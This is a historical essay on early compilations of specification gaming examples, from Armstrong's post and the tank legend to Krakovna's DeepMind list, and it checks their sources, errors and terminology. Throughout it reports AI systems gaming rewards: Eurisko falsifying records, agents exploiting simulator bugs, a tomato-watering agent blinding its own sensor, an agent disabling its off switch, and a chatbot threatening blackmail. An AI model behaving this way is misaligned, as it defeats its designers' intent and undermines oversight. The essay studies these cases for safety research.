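The anthology's organisers asked researchers for their own stories, but the people who kept the other early lists had mostly taken no part in the experiments they described. They gathered cases from papers, news reports, talks and each other. Their entries are only as reliable as these sources, which range from published experiments to things somebody remembered hearing.

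### Armstrong's post and its readers

*Examples of AI's behaving badly* has six entries, but Armstrong could have written at most four of them in 2015. The fifth is about super-weapons in the computer game Elite Dangerous, which the press reported in 2016. The sixth is about a 2017 finding that programs that classify people's gender from photographs of their irises may be detecting mascara. The other four cover a program that paused Tetris so that it would never lose, a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, a soccer robot that vibrated against the ball, and Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat had written by the early 1980s.

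Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated how valuable each one was. Lenat noticed that the rating of one new rule kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. The rule found the most highly rated concepts and entered its own name as their creator. The rating system may have been reasonable, but the rule falsified the records the ratings were based on, so this case is closer to reward tampering than to a badly chosen reward.

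Readers added their own cases in the comments. One had worked with a school timetabling program meant to minimise students' journeys between two buildings a kilometre apart. A user entered the distances between rooms but forgot the cafeteria, so the program treated it as zero distance from every room. The program then sent students between the buildings through the cafeteria and produced a timetable that it counted as having no travel. This is a clearer case of specification gaming than some of the entries in the post, but Armstrong didn't add it to his list.

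Another reader checked the entries and rejected two. The Elite Dangerous weapons came from a networking bug that mixed up the abilities of different weapons. Neither the news coverage nor the developers' forum post mentioned the game's characters learning to exploit the bug, and players described the effect as random and fairly rare, which would be odd if the characters had learned to exploit it. The same reader attributed the mascara case to biased data and accepted the rest. Armstrong kept both entries, and DeepMind's list later included the weapons too. His readers' checking was useful, but it appears only in the comments below the post.

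### The tank legend

The comments under Armstrong's post also include what may be the best-known story of a machine that learned the wrong thing. In a typical version, the US Army photographs 100 woodland scenes with hidden tanks and 100 without. Researchers train a neural network on half the photographs, and it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Someone then notices that the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

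A reader asked for a citation to the original research, and nobody could supply one. Gwern had already been looking for it, because the story would be a useful warning for AI safety if true, but that search failed, as did several other people's. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a more thorough search, which Gwern seems to have done mainly in autumn 2017, since it draws on several articles and messages from that September and October.

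Gwern found about twenty versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network detects clouds, shadows, the time of day or, in the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version, a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. In 1992 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in an article and called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year in very similar wording but left out the word "legend".

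Gwern's reconstruction starts with a real project from the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of Philco-Ford built a simple layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. He said he had pointed out that the picture with tanks was obviously sunny and the other one cloudy, so the network might just have learned to tell bright from dim. Gwern suspects that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, and that people repeated Fredkin's objection until it became a finding. Nobody corrected the story, because the researchers couldn't publish their classified results and their funding soon went elsewhere.

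Gwern makes a strong case that the story has no known source, but the account of its origin is less certain. Fredkin didn't name the speaker, and Gwern infers the link to Kanal and Randall from the subject and the approximate date. If the link is right, the network could hardly have relied on brightness, because a 1962 report from the same project describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness. Fredkin also never claimed that anyone had confirmed his suspicion, although he was well placed to hear of any confirmation.

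### Why Gwern wanted other examples

Gwern accepts that something like the tank story can happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insect for a recognition program, one class at a time. The insects were in alcohol, where different bubbles formed on different days, and the program learned to recognize the bubbles instead of the insects. Gwern wants people to cite real cases like this one, because a legend can't show how common or serious the problem is, and researchers can't use it to test a tool for finding such faults. A legend may also make people complacent by suggesting that AI systems fail in amusing ways that are easy to spot.

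Gwern also argues that wrong objectives are a bigger worry than biased data. In the tank story, the objective is fine but the photographs are at fault, so more varied photographs would solve the problem. A system that keeps learning also produces useful new examples whenever it makes a mistake. If the objective is wrong, more data doesn't help, and a better algorithm makes things worse. If a warehouse robot earns points by carrying the same parcel past a scanner, learning better would make it do so more often. Gwern thinks wrong objectives are also far more common than seriously biased data, because people think about where their data comes from but tend to neglect the consequences of different mistakes.

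The point about better algorithms is sound, but which problem does more damage is less clear. Gwern cites a 2011 study in which a program that recognised cars fell from 57 to 36 percent accuracy on a different collection of photographs, and finds it encouraging that such programs still did better than chance. A similar fall in a medical program could do serious harm. Mistakes also lead to better training data only if somebody notices them. Gwern also describes a diagnostic program that used annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital they came from, which helped because hospitals specialise in different injuries. The program might have looked accurate as long as only those hospitals used it. Most of Gwern's examples of wrong objectives come from experiments and simulations, so they don't show how much harm such objectives do in ordinary use.

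### The "Alternative Examples" section

Gwern's replacements for the tank story are in a section called "Alternative Examples", which has kept growing. It had 28 entries in April 2026. Five of these are entirely about work from 2019, so at most 23 were there when Krakovna linked to it in April 2018, and some of those 23 may also have been added later.

Gwern introduces the section by regretting that there are "no particularly comprehensive lists" of such cases apart from the anthology, and by inviting suggestions. Gwern can't have written the sentence in this form before March 2018, when the anthology appeared. Gwern seems to have commented on Armstrong's post and quotes Irpan's essay at length, so evidently didn't regard either as comprehensive. The sentence was still there in 2026, long after Krakovna's list had become longer than Gwern's, so it is reasonable evidence of how the available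 lists looked to a well-read collector in spring 2018, but not in later years.

Most entries cite a paper, and Gwern often quotes the relevant passage, so a sceptic can see what the researchers wrote. Others have much weaker support. Gwern attributes one story to someone known only by a username: a mission planner for Mars supposedly maximised the total number of days its crew survived by killing two-thirds of them. Another story, about an image classifier that worked out the labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive, comes from a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. These stories may be true, but the case for citing only real examples applies to them too, and Gwern doesn't mark them as unconfirmed.

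### AI Impacts and Irpan in February 2018

Two more collections appeared within three days of each other. AI Impacts published its page on 11 February 2018. The page also included solutions that were simply good, so anyone who wanted only examples of specification gaming would have had to pick them out. It invited comments but, unlike Armstrong's post, received none.

Irpan used examples to explain what goes wrong in reinforcement learning, not to compile a list. He thought newcomers kept underestimating the field's difficulty because researchers write up successes far more readily than failures. OpenAI's boat-race article had annoyed him at first because its point seemed "blindingly obvious", but when he wrote his own essay, he realised that the boat was the most compelling video of the problem. He described the boat as collecting power-ups that would help it finish faster, whereas OpenAI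 mentioned only targets.

Three more of his cases come from published work. In 1996 Adrian Thompson reported that an evolutionary algorithm had designed a circuit that would not work without a logic gate that was connected to nothing. At the software company Salesforce, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a program to summarise articles, rewarding it directly for a high ROUGE score, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference text. It achieved the highest score of the models they compared but wrote fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race.", and they chose a different model.

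Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which rests on the table when the block is upright. Tipping the block onto its side raises that face without lifting the block, so the agent learned to do that. Irpan describes only this failure, but Gwern quotes the paper on two others. Sometimes the arm gripped the block in a way unsuitable for stacking. Sometimes it held on and never stacked the block, because letting go would have lost it the reward for gripping before it received the reward for stacking.

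Irpan also tells three anecdotes he heard from other researchers. In the first, a colleague's agent had to navigate a room, and an episode ended without penalty if it walked out of bounds. The agent learned to leave. If, to use invented numbers, it lost 1 point per step and earned 10 for reaching a target 30 steps away, it would finish with −20 points by reaching the target but −2 by walking out after two steps. In the second, a robot arm had to reach a point above a table, but the point's position was defined relative to the table, which wasn't fixed to the floor. The arm hit the table so hard that it fell over, and the point happened to land at the end of the arm.

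In the third, a simulated hand had to hammer in a nail. It punched the nail in with its own limbs, so the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer. The hand then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

Irpan says that all three accounts are second-hand and that he hasn't seen videos of them, though he finds them plausible after his own troubles with reinforcement learning. His experience is some evidence that such things happen, but readers can't check these cases. Gwern copied the anecdotes along with the warning. In June 2018 Irpan added a note asking people to cite the original papers rather than his essay for its examples, which is impossible for these three because he doesn't name a paper for any of them.

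### Catherine Olsson's missing list

Krakovna thanked Catherine Olsson, a machine-learning researcher, along with Gwern and Irpan for "collecting and contributing examples". No list under Olsson's name has been found. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the blog post, the three links to earlier lists go to Gwern's section, Irpan's essay and the anthology. Krakovna didn't link to Armstrong's post there, although in *The many ways AIs behave badly* he later referred readers to her list.

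Olsson shares credit for two entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the saved copy of the DeepMind list, one with Armstrong and the other with Gwern. The links lead to Armstrong's and Gwern's pages. She may have kept a private list, or she may have sent individual cases to Krakovna or to Gwern, who had asked for suggestions. Krakovna's thanks are good evidence that Olsson helped but don't establish that she had a separate list.

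### The same cases on different lists

Armstrong's six entries and the seven cases in Irpan's discussion of reward functions don't overlap. Gwern's page includes 12 of these 13 cases, though it lists the mascara case under biased data. The exception is Elite Dangerous, which was probably just a bug. All 12 were public before April 2018, so if Gwern had already added them by then, someone who read only that page would have missed very little in Armstrong's and Irpan's.

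The Tetris, bicycle and soccer cases were on Armstrong's list first, and all three went on to the DeepMind list.

| Case | Armstrong | Gwern | Saved copy of the DeepMind list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Program pauses the game so as never to lose | Same, with the title of the original paper | Same paper; names nobody as having supplied the case |
| Bicycle | Rides in tiny circles near the start | Circles around the goal | Gwern's wording, credited to Gwern |
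| Soccer robot | Reported in a personal communication to Stuart Russell | Reported in a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues | Ng and colleagues as authors, credited to Gwern |

Tom Murphy wrote the Tetris program and described it in a 2013 paper. It played Nintendo games by reading the console's raw memory. Armstrong and Gwern both wrote that it pauses the game "to never lose at Tetris", wording unusual enough to suggest that one copied the other or both copied someone else. Both kept editing their pages, so the match doesn't show who used the phrase first.

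The two versions of the bicycle story can't both be right. If the rider goes round a circle 20 metres across with the goal outside it, each lap takes it 20 metres closer, which earns a reward, and then 20 metres further away, which brings no penalty. If the goal is at the centre of the circle, the distance never changes and the rider earns nothing for progress. Armstrong's version, with circles near the start, therefore fits the reward better. The DeepMind list copies Gwern's version word for word, so it repeats any mistake in it.

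The soccer story has the least evidence of the three. David Andre and Astro Teller were training a robot and rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. They told Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 1999 paper that Gwern cites. Armstrong's entry shows that the story was published as a personal communication. Gwern still names Andre and Teller but omits that detail, and the row in the saved copy names only Ng and colleagues, as though they had trained the robot themselves.

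## Tracing and checking the entries in DeepMind's list

Krakovna's list had 30 entries when she published it in April 2018. By the time LessWrong's users reviewed the site's 2018 posts, readers had submitted 20 more through the form, and she said she had spent only about ten hours on the list so far. She credited the "hard work" of finding and summarising the cases to Gwern, Lehman, Olsson, Irpan and the others whose lists she had drawn on, and to the people who submitted examples. She herself put the entries into a common format, clarified or shortened some of the summaries, and decided whether each case really was specification gaming.

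Ten hours for 50 entries comes to 12 minutes each, and some of that time must have gone on the blog post and the form. Twelve minutes is enough to read a summary, tidy the wording and open the link, but not to read the original paper. Krakovna's figure was only an estimate, but even with twice the time she probably couldn't have compared most entries closely with their sources.

### How the list grew and shrank

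Submissions seem to have come in bursts. Under a copy of the post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, Krakovna said that "recent attention" had brought in a number of new ones. Krakovna and colleagues gave the total as around 60 in April 2020, and the saved copy has 62. Only one of those 62 describes work published after 2019. In that example, a simulated cheetah reached absurd speeds by spinning, because the physics software couldn't handle the numbers. The list had almost stopped growing by 2021, although Krakovna had promised that it would be "comprehensive and up-to-date".

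The list later began growing again. A copy mistakenly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the name of a related list, has 69 entries, the newest from 2023. Nine of them are new, and most of these are about language models such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Neither copy has anywhere near the "hundreds of examples" that Longterm Wiki reports for the database.

No complete copy of the 2018 spreadsheet has come to light. Articles that quoted the list show that it also lost entries, since three of the rows they quote are not in the saved copy. Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem* (2018) includes a row about a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. *How AI Agents Cheat*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes one about a skin cancer detector that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes the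 ruler row and one about a pneumonia detector that identified which X-ray machine had taken the picture. It also quotes a row about a football simulation from 2019, so the two medical rows were still on the list in 2019 or later.

No reason for the deletions is on record. A stricter reading of the definition may explain why the medical rows were removed. The skin-cancer program had the right objective, which was to label lesions correctly, and any fault was in its photographs. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern lists the ruler as a possible case of biased data but isn't sure it was a fault, since dermatologists will presumably keep measuring the lesions that worry them. That explanation doesn't work for the car, which is clearly specification gaming. Perhaps its source was too weak, or somebody deleted the row by accident.

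### Where the entries came from

Most rows in the saved copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* name whoever supplied the case. The table counts each row once, under the earlier collection if the row names both a collection and a person.

| Credited source | Rows | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The anthology | 14 | Two name it only as the original source; six share the credit with a person |
| Gwern Branwen | 10 | One shared with Olsson, one with the news site TechCrunch and a reader |
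| Alex Irpan | 2 | |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2 | One shared with Olsson |
| Jan Leike, Ramana Kumar, Matthew Rahtz | 7 | Five from Leike; all three co-wrote the 2020 DeepMind post |
| Rohin Shah | 3 | |
| Alex Meiburg | 2 | |
| Ten other people | 10 | One each |
| Anonymous users of the form | 4 | |
| A Tumblr blog; conference talks | 2 | One each |
| Nobody | 6 | |
| Total | 62 | |

The four earlier collections therefore account for 28 rows, or 45 percent. The true share is a little higher, because two uncredited rows were also on those lists. Irpan had discussed the boat race, and the Tetris case opens Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly*. Krakovna credits Thompson's circuit to Irpan and the two Q\*bert bugs to Shah and another reader, Sudhanshu Kasewa, but the journal version of the anthology also includes all three cases. If these are counted, the anthology overlaps with at least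 17 rows.

The launch version seems to have depended much more on earlier lists. Of the 62 rows, 26 came from individual readers or anonymous users of the form, and most of those probably arrived after April 2018. Seven others can't have been there at the start, at least in their present form. Four of Gwern's rows describe papers from 2019, and a fifth cites a TechCrunch article from the last day of 2018. The other two are about a game developer's blog post from October 2018 and a tweet from that November. That leaves 29 rows, close to the 30 that Krakovna started with. Of these, 23 came from the earlier collections, or 79 percent. Adding the boat race and Tetris makes it 25, or 86 percent.

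This reconstruction could be wrong in several places. Some of the 30 original rows have probably disappeared, and a few of the readers may have sent Krakovna their cases before she opened the form. Four of the anthology rows also credit Janelle Shane, whose AI Weirdness post *When algorithms surprise us* (2018) came out on 13 April, 11 days after the launch. Krakovna may have added Shane's name to existing rows, or the rows themselves may have been added after the launch. Either way, the proportions fit her statement that other people had found most of the examples.

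After the launch, the form let people who didn't know Krakovna submit examples from literature she might not know, and it brought in older cases as well as new ones. At least 32 of the 62 rows must be later additions, and no more than 22 describe work that could be newer than the launch, so at least ten are older cases that the first version had missed. Anonymous readers supplied two of these, a 1994 simulation in which a species lived by eating its young and a 2008 project in which evolved players of a strategy game learned to crash it.

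Even the copying from earlier lists was incomplete. Irpan's essay described the article summariser that scored well on ROUGE while writing broken fragments. Krakovna linked to that essay from her first post, but the summariser is missing from the earlier saved copy of her list. It appears only in the later copy, from at least three years after the launch. Either nobody went through Irpan's examples one by one, or Krakovna judged at first that this one didn't qualify.

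The credits don't include dates or show who noticed a case first. The bicycle row names Gwern, although Armstrong's post also had the story. A supplier may have written the summary or just sent a link. The credits are more informative where the supplier also did the work. Peter Vamplew supplied a story about his own line-following robot, David Ha one about an agent he had trained, and Jesús Higueras one about a creature in his own video. Four of Leike's five rows come from research on human feedback that he had taken part in. These rows, like the anthology's stories, have the advantage that somebody who was there vouches for them.

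### Clear hacks and doubtful ones

Krakovna wanted behaviours that were clearly hacks, which rules out agents that are just bad at their task. She also checked that submissions fitted the definition and weren't "simply a surprising behavior or solution". In the 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues admitted they had no objective way to tell undesirable solutions from welcome ones. They put the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum and a famous AlphaGo move that surprised human Go experts at the other. The definition has to be applied case by case, and some of the list's entries are hard to classify.

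The evolved radio is a clear example of specification gaming. Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which generates its own regularly repeating signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The output had the right pattern, so the circuit scored well, but it would presumably have gone quiet if somebody had switched the computers off.

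Thompson's circuit is harder to defend as an example of specification gaming. Its task was to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and it did so perfectly. Lehman and colleagues put it among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. The row is based on a logic gate that was necessary even though it was connected to nothing, which is surprising but didn't stop the circuit from doing its job. A better argument for including it, missing from the row, is that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and on the one chip used to evolve it, so it was nearly useless as a design.

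The facts are in doubt for the entry on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent that found a way to make a key reappear after taking it. The row lists this as a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the old console, with a warning that it may be an intentional feature of the game and a link to a Hacker News discussion. If it is a feature, the agent was playing well and the row doesn't belong in the list. Keeping the case with a visible warning was sensible, and Krakovna could have done the same for several others.

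The text generator was a language model that Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training with a two-part score. One part rewarded text that people would rate highly. The other, the KL penalty, subtracted points as the model's writing drifted from that of the original model, which kept it readable. A programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The table shows the effect with invented numbers, where the penalty is one point per unit of drift.

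| Text | Rating | Drift | Intended score: rating − drift | Everything reversed: drift − rating | With the second reversal: −rating − drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 6 | −9 | 9 | −3 |

Reversing everything would make gibberish the highest-scoring output, and the researchers would have noticed the problem at once. The second reversal penalizes drift again, so the highest-scoring output is fluent and offensive. The model satisfied the score it was given and defeated its designers' purpose, which fits the literal definition of specification gaming. But it didn't find a loophole. The score rewarded the opposite of what the researchers wanted, so any competent learner would have done the same. If the list is for clear hacks, this entry should be classed as a bug instead.

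Other doubtful rows have no designer whose goal could be gamed, or have several people with different goals. In the 1994 simulation, organisms needed energy to survive but giving birth used none, so one species mostly sat still, mated and ate its offspring. The species exploited a badly balanced world, but nobody had written a fitness function for the organisms. Eurisko is listed for winning a war game called Trillion Credit Squadron two years in a row, partly by spending the whole budget on a huge number of defenceless ships that couldn't move. Lenat presumably wanted his program to win, so if it defeated anybody's intention, it was that of the people who wrote the tournament rules.

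Five more entries are doubtful. One is the robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper. The Elite Dangerous weapons came from a networking fault, and the simulated runners' hops and dives may only be odd ways of running. The creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves, in a game about evolution, again had no stated objective. The fifth entry describes a general weakness of agents that plan with a learned model of the world, not a particular incident. With the five doubtful entries already described, that makes ten of the 62, though a stricter or more lenient reader could count a few more or fewer. The other 52 fit the definition well. Only ten to twelve of the anthology's 27 titled entries do, so Krakovna's sorting saved readers a lot of work.

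### What the entries rest on

Lehman and colleagues called their first-hand accounts fact-checked, but Krakovna never made a similar claim for the spreadsheet. She mentioned format, wording and fit with the definition when describing her own work, but not checking whether the stories were true. At least one reader still valued the list because its examples, unlike ones made up on the spot, had really happened.

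Most rows cite a research paper or a post from the laboratory that did the work. The other thirteen rely on sources including three videos, two blog posts by developers or researchers, a set of slides, a bug report, a games-news article and a magazine feature that covers both Eurisko stories. The form of publication isn't a good guide to reliability. Higueras's video of a creature snapping out of bounds is better evidence than a paper's passing remark about somebody else's robot, because viewers can see the behaviour.

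Two rows have much less evidence to support them. One comes from a tweet by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, who described attaching a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors, so the Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. The story reached the list through a Tumblr blog, and the row has no video or data. The other is Gwern's story of the image classifier and the hard drive, which rests on a single Hacker News comment. Both stories are plausible. The spreadsheet cites the comment as "Ierymenko, 2013", in the same style as a journal article, so readers have to look at the next column to see that the source is a comment.

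The summaries introduce mistakes of their own. The row on Eurisko's false authorship describes a "game-playing agent" that accrued points. Eurisko did play a war game, but the false authorship arose while it was inventing rules of thumb, so the row seems to combine two separate stories. About fifteen rows quote all or part of their source, which makes them clumsy to read but less prone to such mistakes.

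A shortened account can also leave out the clever part of an exploit. One row describes simulated soft robots that sank into the floor between time steps and gained energy when the software pushed them out. The row implies that the simulation just happened to be coarse, but Lehman and colleagues explain that the robots had evolved to make it so. The simulator set the length of its time steps by the number of cells in a robot's body, with longer steps for smaller bodies. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which lengthened the steps enough for their lowest cells to pass into the ground undetected. The researchers fixed this by raising the minimum body size, adjusting the calculation of the time step and increasing the damping on contact with the ground.

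Sometimes the two collections contradict each other. In one Q\*bert exploit, the agent repeatedly lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. According to the spreadsheet, killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, but according to the anthology, the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Patryk Chrabaszcz, who ran the experiment, co-wrote the anthology, which would normally be a reason to prefer its version. But the spreadsheet row links to the paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, and checking that paper is safer than trusting either summary.

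### The mushroom pictures

The row on mushrooms misdescribes its source. It describes neural networks that were evolved to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but exploited the alternating order of the data and learned nothing about the "input images". The row cites the anthology, whose account doesn't involve images or classifying mushrooms.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task loses what it knew before. They evolved networks to control simulated agents. Each agent came across the same objects several times and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so agents couldn't inherit the answers and had to learn them during their lives. The anthology's retelling gives an apple as an example of something edible and a mushroom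 as an example of something poisonous.

Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could refuse the object that came after a reward and eat the next one without identifying either. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

It isn't clear who added the images. Lehman and colleagues compare the networks' feat to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by colour, and someone summarising the story in a hurry could easily think it involved pictures of mushrooms. The mistake also obscures why the case belongs on the list. A classifier that exploits the order of its pictures looks like another example of flawed data, similar to the skin-cancer program and its rulers. The real agents, however, collected rewards for eating without the learning that the rewards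 were meant to encourage.

Other writers repeated the mistake. *How AI Agents Cheat* and Healthcare Economist copied the row word for word. Boing Boing described a system trained on "alternating pictures" of poisonous and harmless mushrooms. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) went further and said that the model proved unreliable in the real world, although the experiment was a simulation and nobody had tried the networks on real mushrooms.

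By then the mushroom story had come to resemble the tank legend, with a set of pictures, an accidental clue and a failure outside the laboratory. Gwern had recommended real examples as a cure for such legends, but this real example was turning into one within months. Unlike the tank legend, for which nobody could find a source, the mushroom row linked to both the anthology and the original paper, so anyone who doubted it could check what had happened. Even so, the wording was still in the saved copy, which dates from 2021 or later.

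### The rewritten version

The list's format changed at some point. In *Goal Misgeneralisation*, most rows separate the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal (the one the designers actually set). Krakovna was probably referring to this format when she thanked Vamplew for "more structured and informative descriptions", since the early text of her post doesn't include those thanks.

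The new columns make many cases easier to follow. In the old version, the pancake row described a robot throwing a pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground. The new row adds that the goal was to flip pancakes and that the reward was for time in the air, so readers can see how the two differed. The new version also corrects several mistakes. It no longer describes Eurisko as playing a game when it claimed authorship. It identifies tic-tac-toe as the game in which a program learned to pass forever, where the old row mentioned only a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo. The soccer row now names the people who trained the robot, as cited by Ng and colleagues, although it gives David Andre's name as "Andrew".

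The format also encourages compilers to supply an intention where the source doesn't give one. The list gives the intended goal for Thompson's circuit as a "connected digital circuit". In the anthology's account, the aim was only to tell two frequencies apart, and connectedness seems to have been added to the goal because the circuit lacked it. The intended goal listed for the PlayFun program is to play Tetris "in a human-like manner". That may be a fair guess at what a person would want from a game-playing program, but anyone can make a surprising solution look like a hack by adding "in the normal way" to the goal afterwards.

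Some of the new language-model rows have the same weakness. Two concern Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insisted to one user that December 2022 was still in the future and threatened another with blackmail. Both rows list the misspecified goal as predicting the most likely next word. This was a guess, because Microsoft had not published how it trained the chatbot, which might equally have failed to learn what the company was rewarding. A row about an image generator is much stronger. When asked for five tigers, the generator produced a picture containing the words "five tigers", which evidently earned it a good score.

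The rewriting also introduced new errors. The row about creatures that suffocated themselves now describes the cannibals from the 1994 simulation, which already have their own row. The warning that the key in Montezuma's Revenge might be an intended feature is gone. The row for the flipped-sign text generator now gives the researchers' intended goal, writing coherent text that earns positive human feedback, as the misspecified goal. When the sign was flipped, the model avoided positive feedback.

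Whoever made the copy may have introduced some of these faults. The copy lacks both the mushroom and Roomba rows, but a reader quoted the Roomba row from the list together with the new Bing rows, so it was probably still on the spreadsheet. If Krakovna removed only the mushroom row, she or someone helping her may have checked it against its source.

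## Comparing the names and explanations each collection gave

Popov and colleagues' robot arm, which turned a Lego block over instead of stacking it, appears in Irpan's essay, in Gwern's section and on Krakovna's DeepMind list. Irpan used it to show how hard it is to write a good reward. Gwern wanted real cases to replace a legend about biased data, and Krakovna wanted examples of a general problem with specifying tasks.

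| Collection | Name for the behaviour | What the compiler blamed | Lesson for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's boat-race post | Faulty reward functions | Proxies chosen because they are easy to measure | Teach agents by demonstration and feedback |
| The anthology | "Selection gone wild", later misspecified fitness functions | Evolution's inventiveness, and scores that miss the researcher's goal | Treat digital evolution as real evolution, and watch what it produces |
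| Armstrong | AIs behaving badly | No single cause | Think about how AI might misbehave |
| Gwern | No fixed name | Wrong objectives more than biased data | Cite real cases, and worry about objectives |
| Irpan | Reward hacking, among other failures | Agents that overfit to whatever the reward captures | Expect reinforcement learning to be difficult |
| Krakovna | Specification gaming | Poorly specified objectives | Look for general solutions |

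OpenAI's name, "faulty reward function", places the fault in the score, Armstrong's places it in the AI, and the anthology's title treats the behaviour as an achievement. OpenAI's was the most accurate for the systems of that time, because the boat did exactly what its training rewarded. But the name suggests that the designers only have to correct that one function.

Krakovna's term, "specification gaming", also implies that the objective is at fault, though the word "gaming" puts some of the blame on the agent. In the first comment under her blog post, preserved on Longterm Wiki, the commenter objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to violate it. That criticism is fair for the 2018 list, since an evolved circuit, for example, doesn't know what anybody wants. It applies less to recent language models, which can read an instruction and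 reason about how somebody will check the result.

### What the name joins together

"Reward" is a term from reinforcement learning and "fitness" is one from evolutionary computation, but people in both fields have to specify objectives. Krakovna's term, "specification gaming", therefore let her list the bicycle that rode in circles alongside the towers that counted as jumpers in Krcah's simulator. In both cases an automatic search found the easiest way to raise a score, and someone who designs rewards can learn from either.

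The shared name covers two kinds of algorithm that are scored differently. An evolutionary algorithm usually needs only one score for each candidate, at the end of its trial, but a reinforcement learning agent often needs shaping rewards as well, and these create opportunities for exploits that a single final score would not.

The name also covers both badly designed objectives and faulty simulators. In the anthology's aircraft landing example, the problem was the simulator rather than the goal, and Lehman and colleagues put such cases in a separate category. *AI Finds A Way* similarly separates flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from badly constrained environments, which they fix by repairing bugs or enforcing rules they had left unstated. But it says the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together.

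In the 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by widening "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. Under this definition, the aircraft simulator is part of the specification, so its overflow error is a mistake in the specification. This is a reasonable use of the word, but calling a task "misspecified" then no longer distinguishes a faulty reward from a faulty simulator. The anthology's separate categories are therefore more useful for repairing an experiment, though Krakovna's single term better supports an argument that the problem is general.

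### Where the term came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, had already treated these cases as one problem in 2016. It used "reward hacking" for solutions that are "valid in some literal sense but don't meet the designer's intent". Its examples included an evolved circuit that became a radio, agents that win video games through glitches, and agents that tamper with their own reward. Krakovna's 2018 post changed the name to "specification gaming" but changed the scope much less. It describes a solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem", and links the words "hacking the reward function" to the 2016 paper.

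Leike and colleagues, including Krakovna, used an intermediate name, "reward gaming", when they published their gridworlds in November 2017. They illustrated it with the boat race and a second environment, in which an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them and each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered, so it earns the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

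The same paper describes a wider class of "specification problems", in which the visible reward differs from what the designers want. These include reward gaming and cases where an agent disables its off switch because being stopped would reduce its reward. Both words in "specification gaming" therefore appeared in a paper that Krakovna had co-written less than five months before she published the list. She didn't explain why she replaced "reward" with "specification", but the new term suited a list with so many evolutionary cases.

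An online glossary entry from August 2026 credits Krakovna and colleagues with coining the term in 2018. The entry is weak evidence, and Krakovna is the only author of the April 2018 post. But she defined the term in that post without citing anyone for it, and no earlier use has been found. She was probably the first to publish it in this sense, although she may have heard it in conversation at DeepMind.

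Other researchers adopted the term quickly. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) uses "specification gaming" in its abstract and keywords, and takes the definition from Krakovna's post. The article, which the journal received in February 2019, also lists competing names, including faulty reward functions, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, strategic behaviour and reward hacking. It adds distributional shift, a different problem in which a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on and may fail even if its objective is correct. A clear definition attached to a list of examples was useful because so many loosely related names were in use.

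### The argument from fifty loopholes

Krakovna argued on LessWrong that a long list was more persuasive than one example, because people who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designers could just close that loophole. One loophole may look obvious once somebody has found it, she wrote, but 50 of them are "much less so". She concluded that fixing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale and that safety problems need general solutions.

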